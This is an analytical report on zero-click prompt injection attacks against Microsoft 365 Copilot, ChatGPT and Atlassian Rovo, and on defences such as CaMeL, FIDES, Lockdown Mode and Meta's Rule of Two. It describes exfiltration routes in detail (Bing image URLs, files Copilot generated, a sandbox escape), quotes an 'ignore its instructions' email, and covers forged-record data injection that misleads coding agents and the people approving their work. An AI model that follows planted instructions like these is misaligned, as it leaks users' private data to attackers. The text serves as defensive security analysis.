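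All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when a user asks an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of them. The attacks differ in how the data leaves.

| Exit | CVE number | Date Microsoft patched it |
|---|---|---|
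| Image request through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| Files that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

In the Bing attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, the browser requested the image, and Microsoft's servers passed the data on. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this route to the one SearchLeak used and notes that SearchLeak needed a click. Cato reported to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so data could still leave through Bing about eight weeks or more after Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated.

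The attack through files used Copilot's newer ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the company's storage. The planted text made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and sent the data out. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the document. A filter on Copilot's answers could not have caught it, and neither could the browser's allow-list, because the browser did not make the request.

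Copilot can also write and run short programs. Microsoft's documentation says that each run gets a new virtual machine, which the system destroys afterwards, and that software scans the code for malicious patterns as it runs. The machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic", which Microsoft says prevents data from leaving. Cato's researchers got around the network restriction and sent data straight to an outside server, which destroying the machine afterwards cannot undo. Rubrik's ChatMate attack also escaped Copilot's sandbox, by breaking into the server underneath.

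The score for the sandbox flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code feature, but Antipov cautions that nobody has confirmed they had the flaw. The other two CVEs were still only reserved when Cato published, so they had no public scores.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals, and adjust the next attempt in response. Nasr and colleagues broke nearly every defence they tested with this kind of adaptive attack, and here it was used on a commercial product. EchoLeak took its discoverers about three months, but without a comparable figure for ReLeak, it isn't clear how much time the agents saved. Even so, a defence that relies on attackers running out of patience is less effective if software can make the attempts for them.

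### Demonstrations, despite the headlines

The people behind ReLeak and SearchLeak were security researchers who reported the flaws to Microsoft, though some press coverage suggests that criminals used them. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that aims to steal data from victims, and *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) uses similar language about SearchLeak.

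Cato said on 3 December that it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) repeats this, as do Antipov and Faisal, although Faisal's introduction attributes the statement about customers to Microsoft. Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No".

Pascal Geenens, who leads threat intelligence at Radware, warns in eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* that companies cannot see what these agents do in the cloud, a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". He names no victim or incident in the warning, and Radware sells protection against such attacks.

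But Geenens is right about the blind spot, so reports that nobody has exploited these flaws are reliable only if the vendors searched their own records carefully.

### Three ways a flaw can return

News reports tend to describe each of these attacks as the old flaw coming back. That description can mean three things, which point to different causes.

The individual repairs seem to have held. The later attacks on Copilot did not use EchoLeak's footnote-style links or its Teams address, and ZombieAgent did not alter addresses as ShadowLeak had. Neither product clearly shows a vendor repairing a defect incompletely, or undoing the repair in a later update, so that the same attack works again. That would be poor engineering, and the usual remedy is to keep every past attack and run it against each new version before release.

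Bing is the closest to an exception. If Microsoft responded to SearchLeak only by making its filter run earlier, that would have stopped Varonis' attack but left Bing forwarding requests. If it also closed the Bing feature that Varonis used, Cato must have found another. Either way, Microsoft had two warnings. EchoLeak showed that an allow-listed Microsoft service could forward stolen data, and Microsoft could have checked the published list for others, since it had only about thirty distinct entries. SearchLeak then showed that Bing was one. Microsoft may have good reasons to let Copilot show pictures from Bing, but Copilot hardly needs a Bing feature that contacts any address on request. This looks like a failure of ordinary security work, and a more thorough team could probably have prevented it.

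An attacker may also find another way to use an exit that the vendor has kept open because users need it. SearchLeak did this with Copilot's images, and ZombieAgent did it with ChatGPT's browsing tool. In both cases, the repair had blocked only one way of using the exit. ZombieAgent is better evidence of a structural cause than SearchLeak. SearchLeak relied on a filter that ran too late and a service that fetched anything, both flaws that web developers have known about for years. ZombieAgent needed no such bug to get the data out, because ChatGPT was opening web pages as intended and within the rule about addresses.

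Finally, a new feature may create a new way for data to leave. ShadowLeak appeared four months after Deep Research did, and ReLeak used Copilot's abilities to create files and run code. The file attack would still have worked no matter how well Microsoft had repaired its handling of images. The immediate cause here is that the vendor decided to give the assistant another way to contact the outside world and failed to check where the new feature could send data.

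The attacks that arrived by email changed in how they got data out, but they began in much the same way. EchoLeak, made public in June 2025, and ReLeak, made public eighteen months later, both relied on the model following instructions in a stranger's email, as did ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent at another company. We would expect this pattern if the cause lay in the shared design and the vendors were mostly blocking the routes by which data left.

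This evidence is not conclusive. Microsoft may have made Copilot much harder to fool in those eighteen months, and three successful attacks don't show how many attempts failed. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made", but Cato has an interest in selling protection. Success rates for the same attacks on Copilot in 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence.

### The case for patching one attack at a time

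Vendors did block every one of these attacks after researchers reported them. Microsoft's server-side fixes also protected all its customers at once. With older kinds of business software, many customers would have remained exposed for months after a patch came out.

They can also say that the repeated failures are less alarming than they sound. Security engineers generally build several layers of protection because they expect any single layer to fail at some point, so a bypass of one layer is a reason to repair it and doesn't prove that the whole approach is wrong. The published accounts give this some support. ShadowLeak's simplest versions failed, and the researchers had to get past several obstacles before it worked reliably. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once.

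Suppose a product has three layers of defence, each of which stops 90 per cent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with one in ten for a single layer.

But the calculation assumes that attackers try attacks at random. The ShadowLeak researchers worked on one obstacle at a time and kept what succeeded. For an attacker who can do that, three layers are roughly three problems to solve in turn, which is far easier than finding a one-in-a-thousand attack by luck. Layers can also fail together when they guard the same place. Copilot's output filter and image allow-list both protected what appeared in the employee's browser, so neither applied when ReLeak sent data out through a saved file.

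Patches also come only after a flaw is discovered. Microsoft took roughly four to seven weeks to close ReLeak's sandbox exit, depending on when in the reporting period Cato disclosed it, and about 12 to 16 weeks to close the other two. Until then, customers relied on nobody else having found the same route. That was probably reasonable when each attack took specialists months to develop, but it becomes riskier as AI agents do more of the searching.

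## Designs meant to remove the whole class, and what they cost

Some defences use ordinary code to limit what the model can do once an attacker has fooled it, which their designers assume will happen eventually. This code applies fixed rules without interpreting the text it handles, so clever wording can't change what it allows. A rule that an assistant may never contact an outside server blocks even attacks not yet invented if they need such a server, but it also disables every useful feature that needs one.

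### Closing exits in ChatGPT

News coverage of ZombieAgent described a rule that checked links in emails against a public index. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a broader check that covers the exact address of any page or image ChatGPT is about to load by itself. The index comes from a crawler, a program that scans the public web without access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

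OpenAI says it decided against using only a list of well-known sites because such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data "through the URL itself", not that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions. Data can still leak through a URL if the user approves the warning. The guarantee also doesn't cover ZombieAgent's method, which leaks data through the choice of pages the agent opens.

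OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the reasoning behind the check, which OpenAI calls Safe Url. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so a sensible company caps the refunds and doesn't rely on the worker to catch every lie. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context), which correspond roughly to entry and exit. Its example is a planted email about restructuring that worked in half of its tests, and OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed.

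OpenAI says it aims to ensure that sensitive data does not leave "silently or without appropriate safeguards". This is weaker than promising that the data will not leave, and it makes the user part of the defence.

Lockdown Mode goes further by removing exits altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts on 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This should also defeat attacks that use the web, like ZombieAgent, because the attacker's server receives nothing.

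OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research, file downloads and the agent that carries out tasks on websites, and it restricts images in answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, it leaves memory and file uploads alone and does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant. It also doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, so an uploaded file that contains them can still cause a wrong answer.

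Connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, are the main gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to other services and changes to them when either would conflict with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to let an app write only if they are sure a malicious outsider can't see the result. An assistant that answers support tickets would fail that test because customers read the answers.

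OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", citing enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. So the mode's guarantee covers only the exits it closes. The mode is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

### Never all three at once

Meta has a more general rule for developers. Under its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. The limit is meant to apply until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse planted instructions. An agent that needs all three abilities should not work without supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions.

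Meta acknowledges that the rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule's third property is broader than the trifecta's because it includes changing things as well as sending data, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files or move money.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

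Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise today's mail and send the summary to their manager. This task needs all three properties, because strangers wrote some of the mail, the mail is private, and the assistant has to send something. Under Meta's rule, the assistant can send the summary if the manager is a trusted recipient or if the employee approves the draft. The rule is safe enough, but it restricts the whole session because a stranger's text might be in it. The assistant would be more useful if it could send what the employee asked for and refuse only what the stranger asked for, which requires tracking who asked for what.

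### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six designs limits the tasks an agent can do.

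The most restrictive design lets the model choose from a fixed set of actions without seeing the results. Another has the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads anything. A third gives each document to a separate model that can return only a simple answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the agent handles the others. The simplest precaution is to delete the user's request from the context once the agent has acted on it, in case the request contained planted text.

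The remaining two designs come closest to a general assistant. One is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output under a name, and the privileged model can use that name in its instructions without seeing the output.

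Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this into CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

### The request, with a hostile email in the inbox

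*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with almost the same request as the one above. One of the emails tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. In an ordinary assistant, the same model that reads this email can also send mail.

In a CaMeL-style design, the privileged model writes a program like the one below before the system opens any email. The model's only inputs are the employee's request and a description of the available tools.

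| Step | What the program does | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches today's mail | Untrusted; each message is readable by its sender and recipients |
| 2 | Has the quarantined model summarise it | Untrusted; readable by people who may read every message |
| 3 | Looks up the manager's address in the company directory | Trusted |
| 4 | Sends the summary to that address | The interpreter checks the policy first |

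In step 2, the quarantined model reads the hostile email and may well follow its instructions. But it can only write text, and that text becomes the summary. The program contains only one instruction to send mail, and that instruction uses the address from the directory. The stranger's request never becomes a call to the mail system, so the policy doesn't have to block it.

The policy matters when untrusted text can affect the details of a planned action. Suppose the directory has no entry for the manager, so the program has the quarantined model find the address in the emails. The hostile email gives a false new address for the manager, which the model returns. The address keeps its untrusted label, so if the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks step 4 however convincing the email was.

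Labels for secrecy are harder to get right. A strict rule about who may read the data would block the summary the employee asked for if the manager hadn't received every message. Costa and colleagues describe a looser policy that allows a disclosure if only trusted sources influenced the decision to make it, since they reason that the user must then have intended it. Someone has to choose between such policies for each tool.

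The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave out an urgent warning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker might also place new instructions in the summary, which could affect a coworker's assistant that reads it.

They give a harder case, in which the user asks the assistant to answer an email using information from other recent mail. If the email came from the attacker, the plan already includes sending the attacker a reply. Hidden text could make the quarantined model add private data to that reply in invisible characters. Fixing the plan in advance would not prevent this. A rule about who may read the data would stop the leak, but it would also block a legitimate reply based on the same mail.

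### Labels that spread

CaMeL has to plan everything before it sees any data, which is impractical for many requests. FIDES, an information-flow control system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time and relies more heavily on labels.

Anything made partly from untrusted data is labeled untrusted. If something is made from several documents, it may go only to people who may read all of them. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. When a model reads several texts, ordinary code can't determine which of them influenced its answer, so the answer gets the combined label of all of them.

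As a result, labels normally only become stricter. Once an assistant has read one email from a stranger, everything it then writes in that conversation counts as untrusted, and a strict policy may stop it from sending anything. If it reads enough confidential files, there may be nobody left who is allowed to see its answer.

FIDES slows this spread by showing the planning model a name in place of untrusted data. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the hidden data and get an answer in a restricted form. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs only a yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to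 the planning model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. This is strong evidence that the checks work as intended, but the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field the benchmark uses for attacks, and nobody in a real company has a list of the fields attackers will use.

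Those tests did not treat showing the user an answer as an action that needed checking. Developers can use FIDES to check answers too, but a product that omitted this check would still allow data to leak through an image in the answer, as happened in EchoLeak.

FIDES also covers only the data that the assistant passes to a tool. An outsider who can see which tools the assistant uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data it has read. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read private data.

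### The cost in finished tasks

The published figures for lost usefulness vary enormously.

| Design and test | Model | Without defence | With defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, under attack | o3 | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| CaMeL with strict tracking, AgentDojo | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% | Choi and colleagues |
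| CaMeL, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four kinds of task. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent that is also subject to policy checks. Those checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 75 to 37 per cent on office tasks and from 93 to 20 per cent on Slack tasks, because its labels spread. FIDES recovers part of that loss, but the drop from 84 to 50 per cent matters more to a company deciding whether to adopt it. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

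CaMeL's best-known result is much more encouraging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent without a defence, and used nearly three times as much text. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes designs of this kind look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan, including shopping, managing code and paying bills. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of these tasks. Without a defence, the three commercial models completed 52 to 60 per cent.

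These tasks also included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An assistant that can't act on new instructions from a web page can't follow that one. But Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this kind, so the zero result doesn't represent ordinary work. An assistant can plan a mail summary in advance, but it can't plan ahead when asked to deal with whatever came in overnight.

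CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, a problem that better programming can only partly overcome.

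### Successors, and gaps in the guarantees

Several groups have extended CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to data from one request to the next. This matters for attacks like ZombieAgent, which plant instructions in one conversation and use them in another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL correctly. They asked a coordinating agent to send a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted but put the summary into its request to a third agent that handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that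 emailed the data out. Nassi and colleagues had exploited a similar handover between Gemini's agents.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, stock attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same attacks always failed against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these results don't measure how much protection the design adds for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model.

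Code that enforces a policy can also have bugs. For example, CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to features of Python that make such dependencies hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose. These faults are serious, but developers can repair them because each value has a correct label, whereas there is often no correct answer to whether a politely worded email is an attack.

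A wrong label at the start is harder to repair. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs assume the user's words are trustworthy, so they wrongly label planted text as trusted when a user pastes it into a request. The same would apply to attacks through links, such as SearchLeak. In that attack, a CaMeL-style planner would have written a program to carry out the attacker's request, and then only a rule limiting where the data could go might have stopped the leak.

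Researchers have also tested these designs mostly against fixed collections of attacks, which proved a poor guide to how well classifiers and training hold up. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions, with an attack written with knowledge of how Progent works. Stock attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The tailored attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and one handwritten attack.

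OpenAI's link check and Lockdown Mode protect users of a shipped assistant. The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from research versions tested on benchmarks, so they don't show how well either design would work with a company's real mailboxes and permissions.

### False data instead of instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around many of these defences. The attacker plants false facts rather than instructions. These facts appear to come from a trusted part of the system, and the assistant uses them when it does the user's task.

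When an assistant fetches mail, the mail system returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The sender field is fairly trustworthy because the mail system fills it in, but the body is whatever the sender wrote. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a false sender. A conventional program processes all of this as body text, but a model may mistake it for two emails, one of them apparently from the user's manager.

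Programs have long guarded against a similar trick by marking any punctuation in the body as ordinary text. This didn't protect the models, which treated the marked punctuation as real. The attack often worked even when it used the wrong punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it succeeded 31 to 43 per cent of the time on records of this kind. Removing all suspicious punctuation mostly stopped the attack, but also damaged web addresses and file names that the assistant needed.

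Choi and colleagues then tested whole agents running GPT-5.2 on an extended version of AgentDojo. Ordinary planted instructions almost never worked, even without an added defence. False data worked 49.1 per cent of the time without a defence and 50.0 per cent with a classifier screening the input. Progent reduced the success rate to 22.2 per cent, and CaMeL without a policy, which is essentially the dual-model pattern, reduced it to 25.0 per cent.

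The dual-model pattern fails here because it controls only what the agent does, and the attacker doesn't need to change the agent's plan. In the mail example, a false record from the manager could supply the wrong address. The program would still contain one instruction to send one summary, but it would send it to the attacker.

CaMeL's normal policy hardly helped, at 23.1 per cent, because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version, which also tracked indirect influences on each value, stopped every attack. It needed only a record that the address came from the body of an email, and didn't have to detect that the address was false.

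Fixing the plan in advance still prevents an attacker from adding a new kind of action, but not from choosing the details of a planned one. Correct labels with a strict policy protect those details, but the assistant then completes 36.5 per cent of tasks instead of 86.5. Closing an exit also still works, because a server that receives no requests receives no data, even if the model has been misled. OpenAI's link check should still reject an address that contains a secret, though false data could influence which public page the assistant opens.

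Human approval is a much weaker defense. It is the usual fallback when a policy blocks something useful, but people tire of being asked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may confirm a prompt without reading it. False data can also mislead an attentive reviewer. Choi and colleagues submitted a malicious code change to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with a description containing a forged record of a harmless change. The agents asked for approval before accepting the change, as they should, but based their explanation to the user on the forgery. A developer could have caught it by inspecting the code separately, but that would have meant doing the review the agent was supposed to do.

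## Why vendors ship before the flaw is solved

A vendor could rule out most of this theft today by removing features such as live web access or the assistant's ability to change plans halfway through a task. The large vendors have mostly decided against that. They sell connected assistants now, add defences over time, and leave some of the risk with their customers.

### What the vendors say about the remaining risk

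OpenAI has been the most explicit about the lack of a fix. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Two months later, OpenAI wrote that injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web. VentureBeat pointed out that security practitioners had known this for years.

OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, current in September 2026, states that some network features carry risks, "especially prompt injections", that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI still releases these features, such as internet access for its coding assistant, Codex, but it puts a warning label on them and lets users decide whether to use them. It offers them outside the standard warranties for its ordinary services.

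The other three companies are less explicit, so their positions have to be inferred partly from what they do. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that some planted instructions still succeed with its detectors on, and it released the model anyway. Google described its protection for Gemini in June 2025 as a layered defence, and Microsoft also uses several overlapping safeguards in Copilot. Using layers implies that any one of them can fail, but customers can't tell from this how much risk Google or Microsoft considers acceptable. Microsoft described Copilot's code sandbox without indicating any remaining risk, though Cato's researchers sent data out of the sandbox.

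The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. This is a fair objection to treating injection as something no design could have avoided. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's practical advice, which is to limit an agent as a company would limit an employee who deals with strangers. Willison points out a difference that makes such limits more important for software. A friend with access to your accounts has social reasons not to abuse it, but nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way.

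### The best case for shipping

If OpenAI is right that nobody will fully solve injection, vendors who wait for a solution will never release a connected assistant. People would go without a tool that can find the right contract or summarise a week of mail, to avoid attacks that have few known victims. Companies accept imperfect security in email and web browsers for similar reasons.

The models have also become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. OpenAI has dropped an older test of attacks through connectors because recent models score too well for it to be useful. The new figures probably overstate the model's resistance, because they come from automated attackers developed under the same programme that OpenAI uses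 for training.

Willison describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally good, a true success rate above about 0.05 per cent would very probably have produced at least one leak (1 − 0.9995^6000 is about 95 per cent). But real attempts vary in quality, and this assistant had been explicitly told never to reveal the secret in response to anything in an email. He was impressed but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

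If an attack manipulates ChatGPT, OpenAI's link check is another layer of defense. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model refuses before the check is needed. When researchers find a way past these defenses, vendors can fix the assistant for every customer at once.

This is a good case for releasing connected assistants in some form, but a much weaker one for particular choices about how to release them. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and Microsoft turned on Copilot's access to private communities without letting administrators turn it off. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is off unless users switch it on. A vendor could accept that injection will never disappear and still leave risky connections off until a customer asks for them.

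The default settings are documented, but the vendors' reasons for choosing them are not. The obvious guess is that the reasons are commercial, since a feature that is off by default gets less use and a rival may offer the same feature switched on. A vendor may also sincerely believe that most customers are better off with the feature. Whatever the motive, vendors have less incentive than their customers to prevent leaks. If an assistant leaks a mailbox, the company that owns the mailbox suffers first, while the vendor suffers mainly through its reputation, and only if someone finds out.

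### What happens to a researcher's report

Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch, ChatMate and the three ReLeak attacks, even where it fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers could at least learn that the flaws had existed.

Other vendors may pay a researcher and fix a flaw without a CVE entry. Atlassian paid $6,000 for RovoBlast, the one-click attack that Varonis found. Bugcrowd published a record, but The Hacker News found no CVE for the flaw. Comparing vendors by CVE count would therefore make Microsoft look worse partly because it publishes more.

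OpenAI offers rewards for injection attacks when researchers show a realistic way to expose users' data. This is sensible, since an attack that only makes a model write a silly poem harms no one. But the rule also rewards researchers for finding a specific route for getting data out, and a vendor can close the report by blocking that route. This may be one reason why so many published fixes concern web addresses and images, and so few concern the model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

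Some vendors initially decide that a report doesn't describe a security flaw. Slack, Google and Anthropic each dismissed or downgraded a report before making a repair or admitting the mistake.

Vendors can make these misjudgements in good faith. OpenAI reports that testers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found ordinary software flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. An employee sorting incoming reports could make the same mistake. Each flaw, on its own, may look harmless to the team responsible for that part of the product.

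### Rovo, from report to publication

Atlassian's handling of Rovo is worth following in detail because the company received two reports of similar attacks and the outcomes were very different.

In April 2026, someone in a Slack group called Champions asked whether hidden instructions in a file could trick Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. Colon (2026) answered "No" in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, a post on Atlassian's user forum, and said Rovo would treat such text as data. Colon, a community volunteer rather than an Atlassian employee, suggested a support ticket for anyone who needed a formal answer, but a customer looking for reassurance would have found it on Atlassian's own site.

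About six weeks later, on 23 May, PromptArmor reported its attack, which used an uploaded guide to do what Colon had ruled out. It found that nothing stopped Rovo from opening an address it had built itself, even one that contained Jira tickets and Confluence pages. OpenAI had introduced a rule against opening such self-built addresses in ChatGPT the previous August, after ShadowLeak.

Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't stop the attack, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening pages. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian does not explain on its page about the setting whether the setting covers addresses that Rovo itself composes and opens. A user who returned to the chat afterwards would see the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

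PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News qualifies that description because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. Both report that Rovo sent the data without asking for approval.

The correspondence was short:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 May | PromptArmor reports the flaw |
| 25 May | Atlassian thanks PromptArmor and assigns a case number |
| 4 June | PromptArmor follows up |
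| 29 July | PromptArmor follows up again |
| 5 August | PromptArmor publishes, having heard nothing more |
| 8 August | The Hacker News finds no update to PromptArmor's report |

This is PromptArmor's account, and The Hacker News reported no public reply from Atlassian. Atlassian may have been working on a fix without saying so. Even if it was, its customers relied for 74 days on a switch that did less than they probably thought, and they learned this from PromptArmor.

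The response to RovoBlast was much better. Bugcrowd lists it as second-highest priority, and Atlassian deployed a fix on 8 July, which the researcher confirmed. The researcher had demonstrated the flaw by taking a private API key from Confluence, and had also tried the method on data from SharePoint and Outlook connectors.

The difference may be because the link flaw was easier to fix. Atlassian could stop a link from submitting a request without changing what Rovo can do for its users. But OpenAI's earlier rule shows that Atlassian could have made PromptArmor's attack harder without removing web access altogether. Neither published account shows whether the July repair affected the attack through files.

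Willison (2025) had also warned earlier about an injection attack on Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to other software. Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed it, and recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker could see.

### What customers can see and change

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, all customers get the fix quickly but can't inspect it. They usually can't compare the old version with the new one, and they may not learn from a short notice which part of the attack the fix stopped. They can try a published attack on their own account, but if it fails, the vendor may only have blocked that particular wording.

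Finding out whether anyone used the flaw beforehand is harder. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the audit trail of that attack looked like ordinary research, because the assistant had searched for documents the employee was allowed to read, as it routinely does. A company would need a record of what the assistant sent out as well as what it looked up, and the vendor may be the only one with that record for requests sent from its servers.

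Customers have more control over what happens next. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes settings that let administrators require approval before ChatGPT reads from or writes to a connected app. Administrators can also restrict the details of an action, such as letting ChatGPT send mail only to addresses at their own company or search only mail from approved senders. The sending rule blocks one way for data to leave the company, and the search rule limits which emails can bring malicious instructions to the model. Ordinary code enforces both rules, so they still apply if the model has been fooled.

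But these rules have to cover every route that matters, and a limit on email recipients doesn't stop data from leaving through a web request. OpenAI warns that it doesn't vet custom connectors, and advises customers to treat anything they send to one as shared outside the company. It also warns that the controls for custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex. Administrators can choose whether new actions in an app become available automatically or wait for review. If they choose the automatic option, a new action may give data another way to leave without the company noticing.

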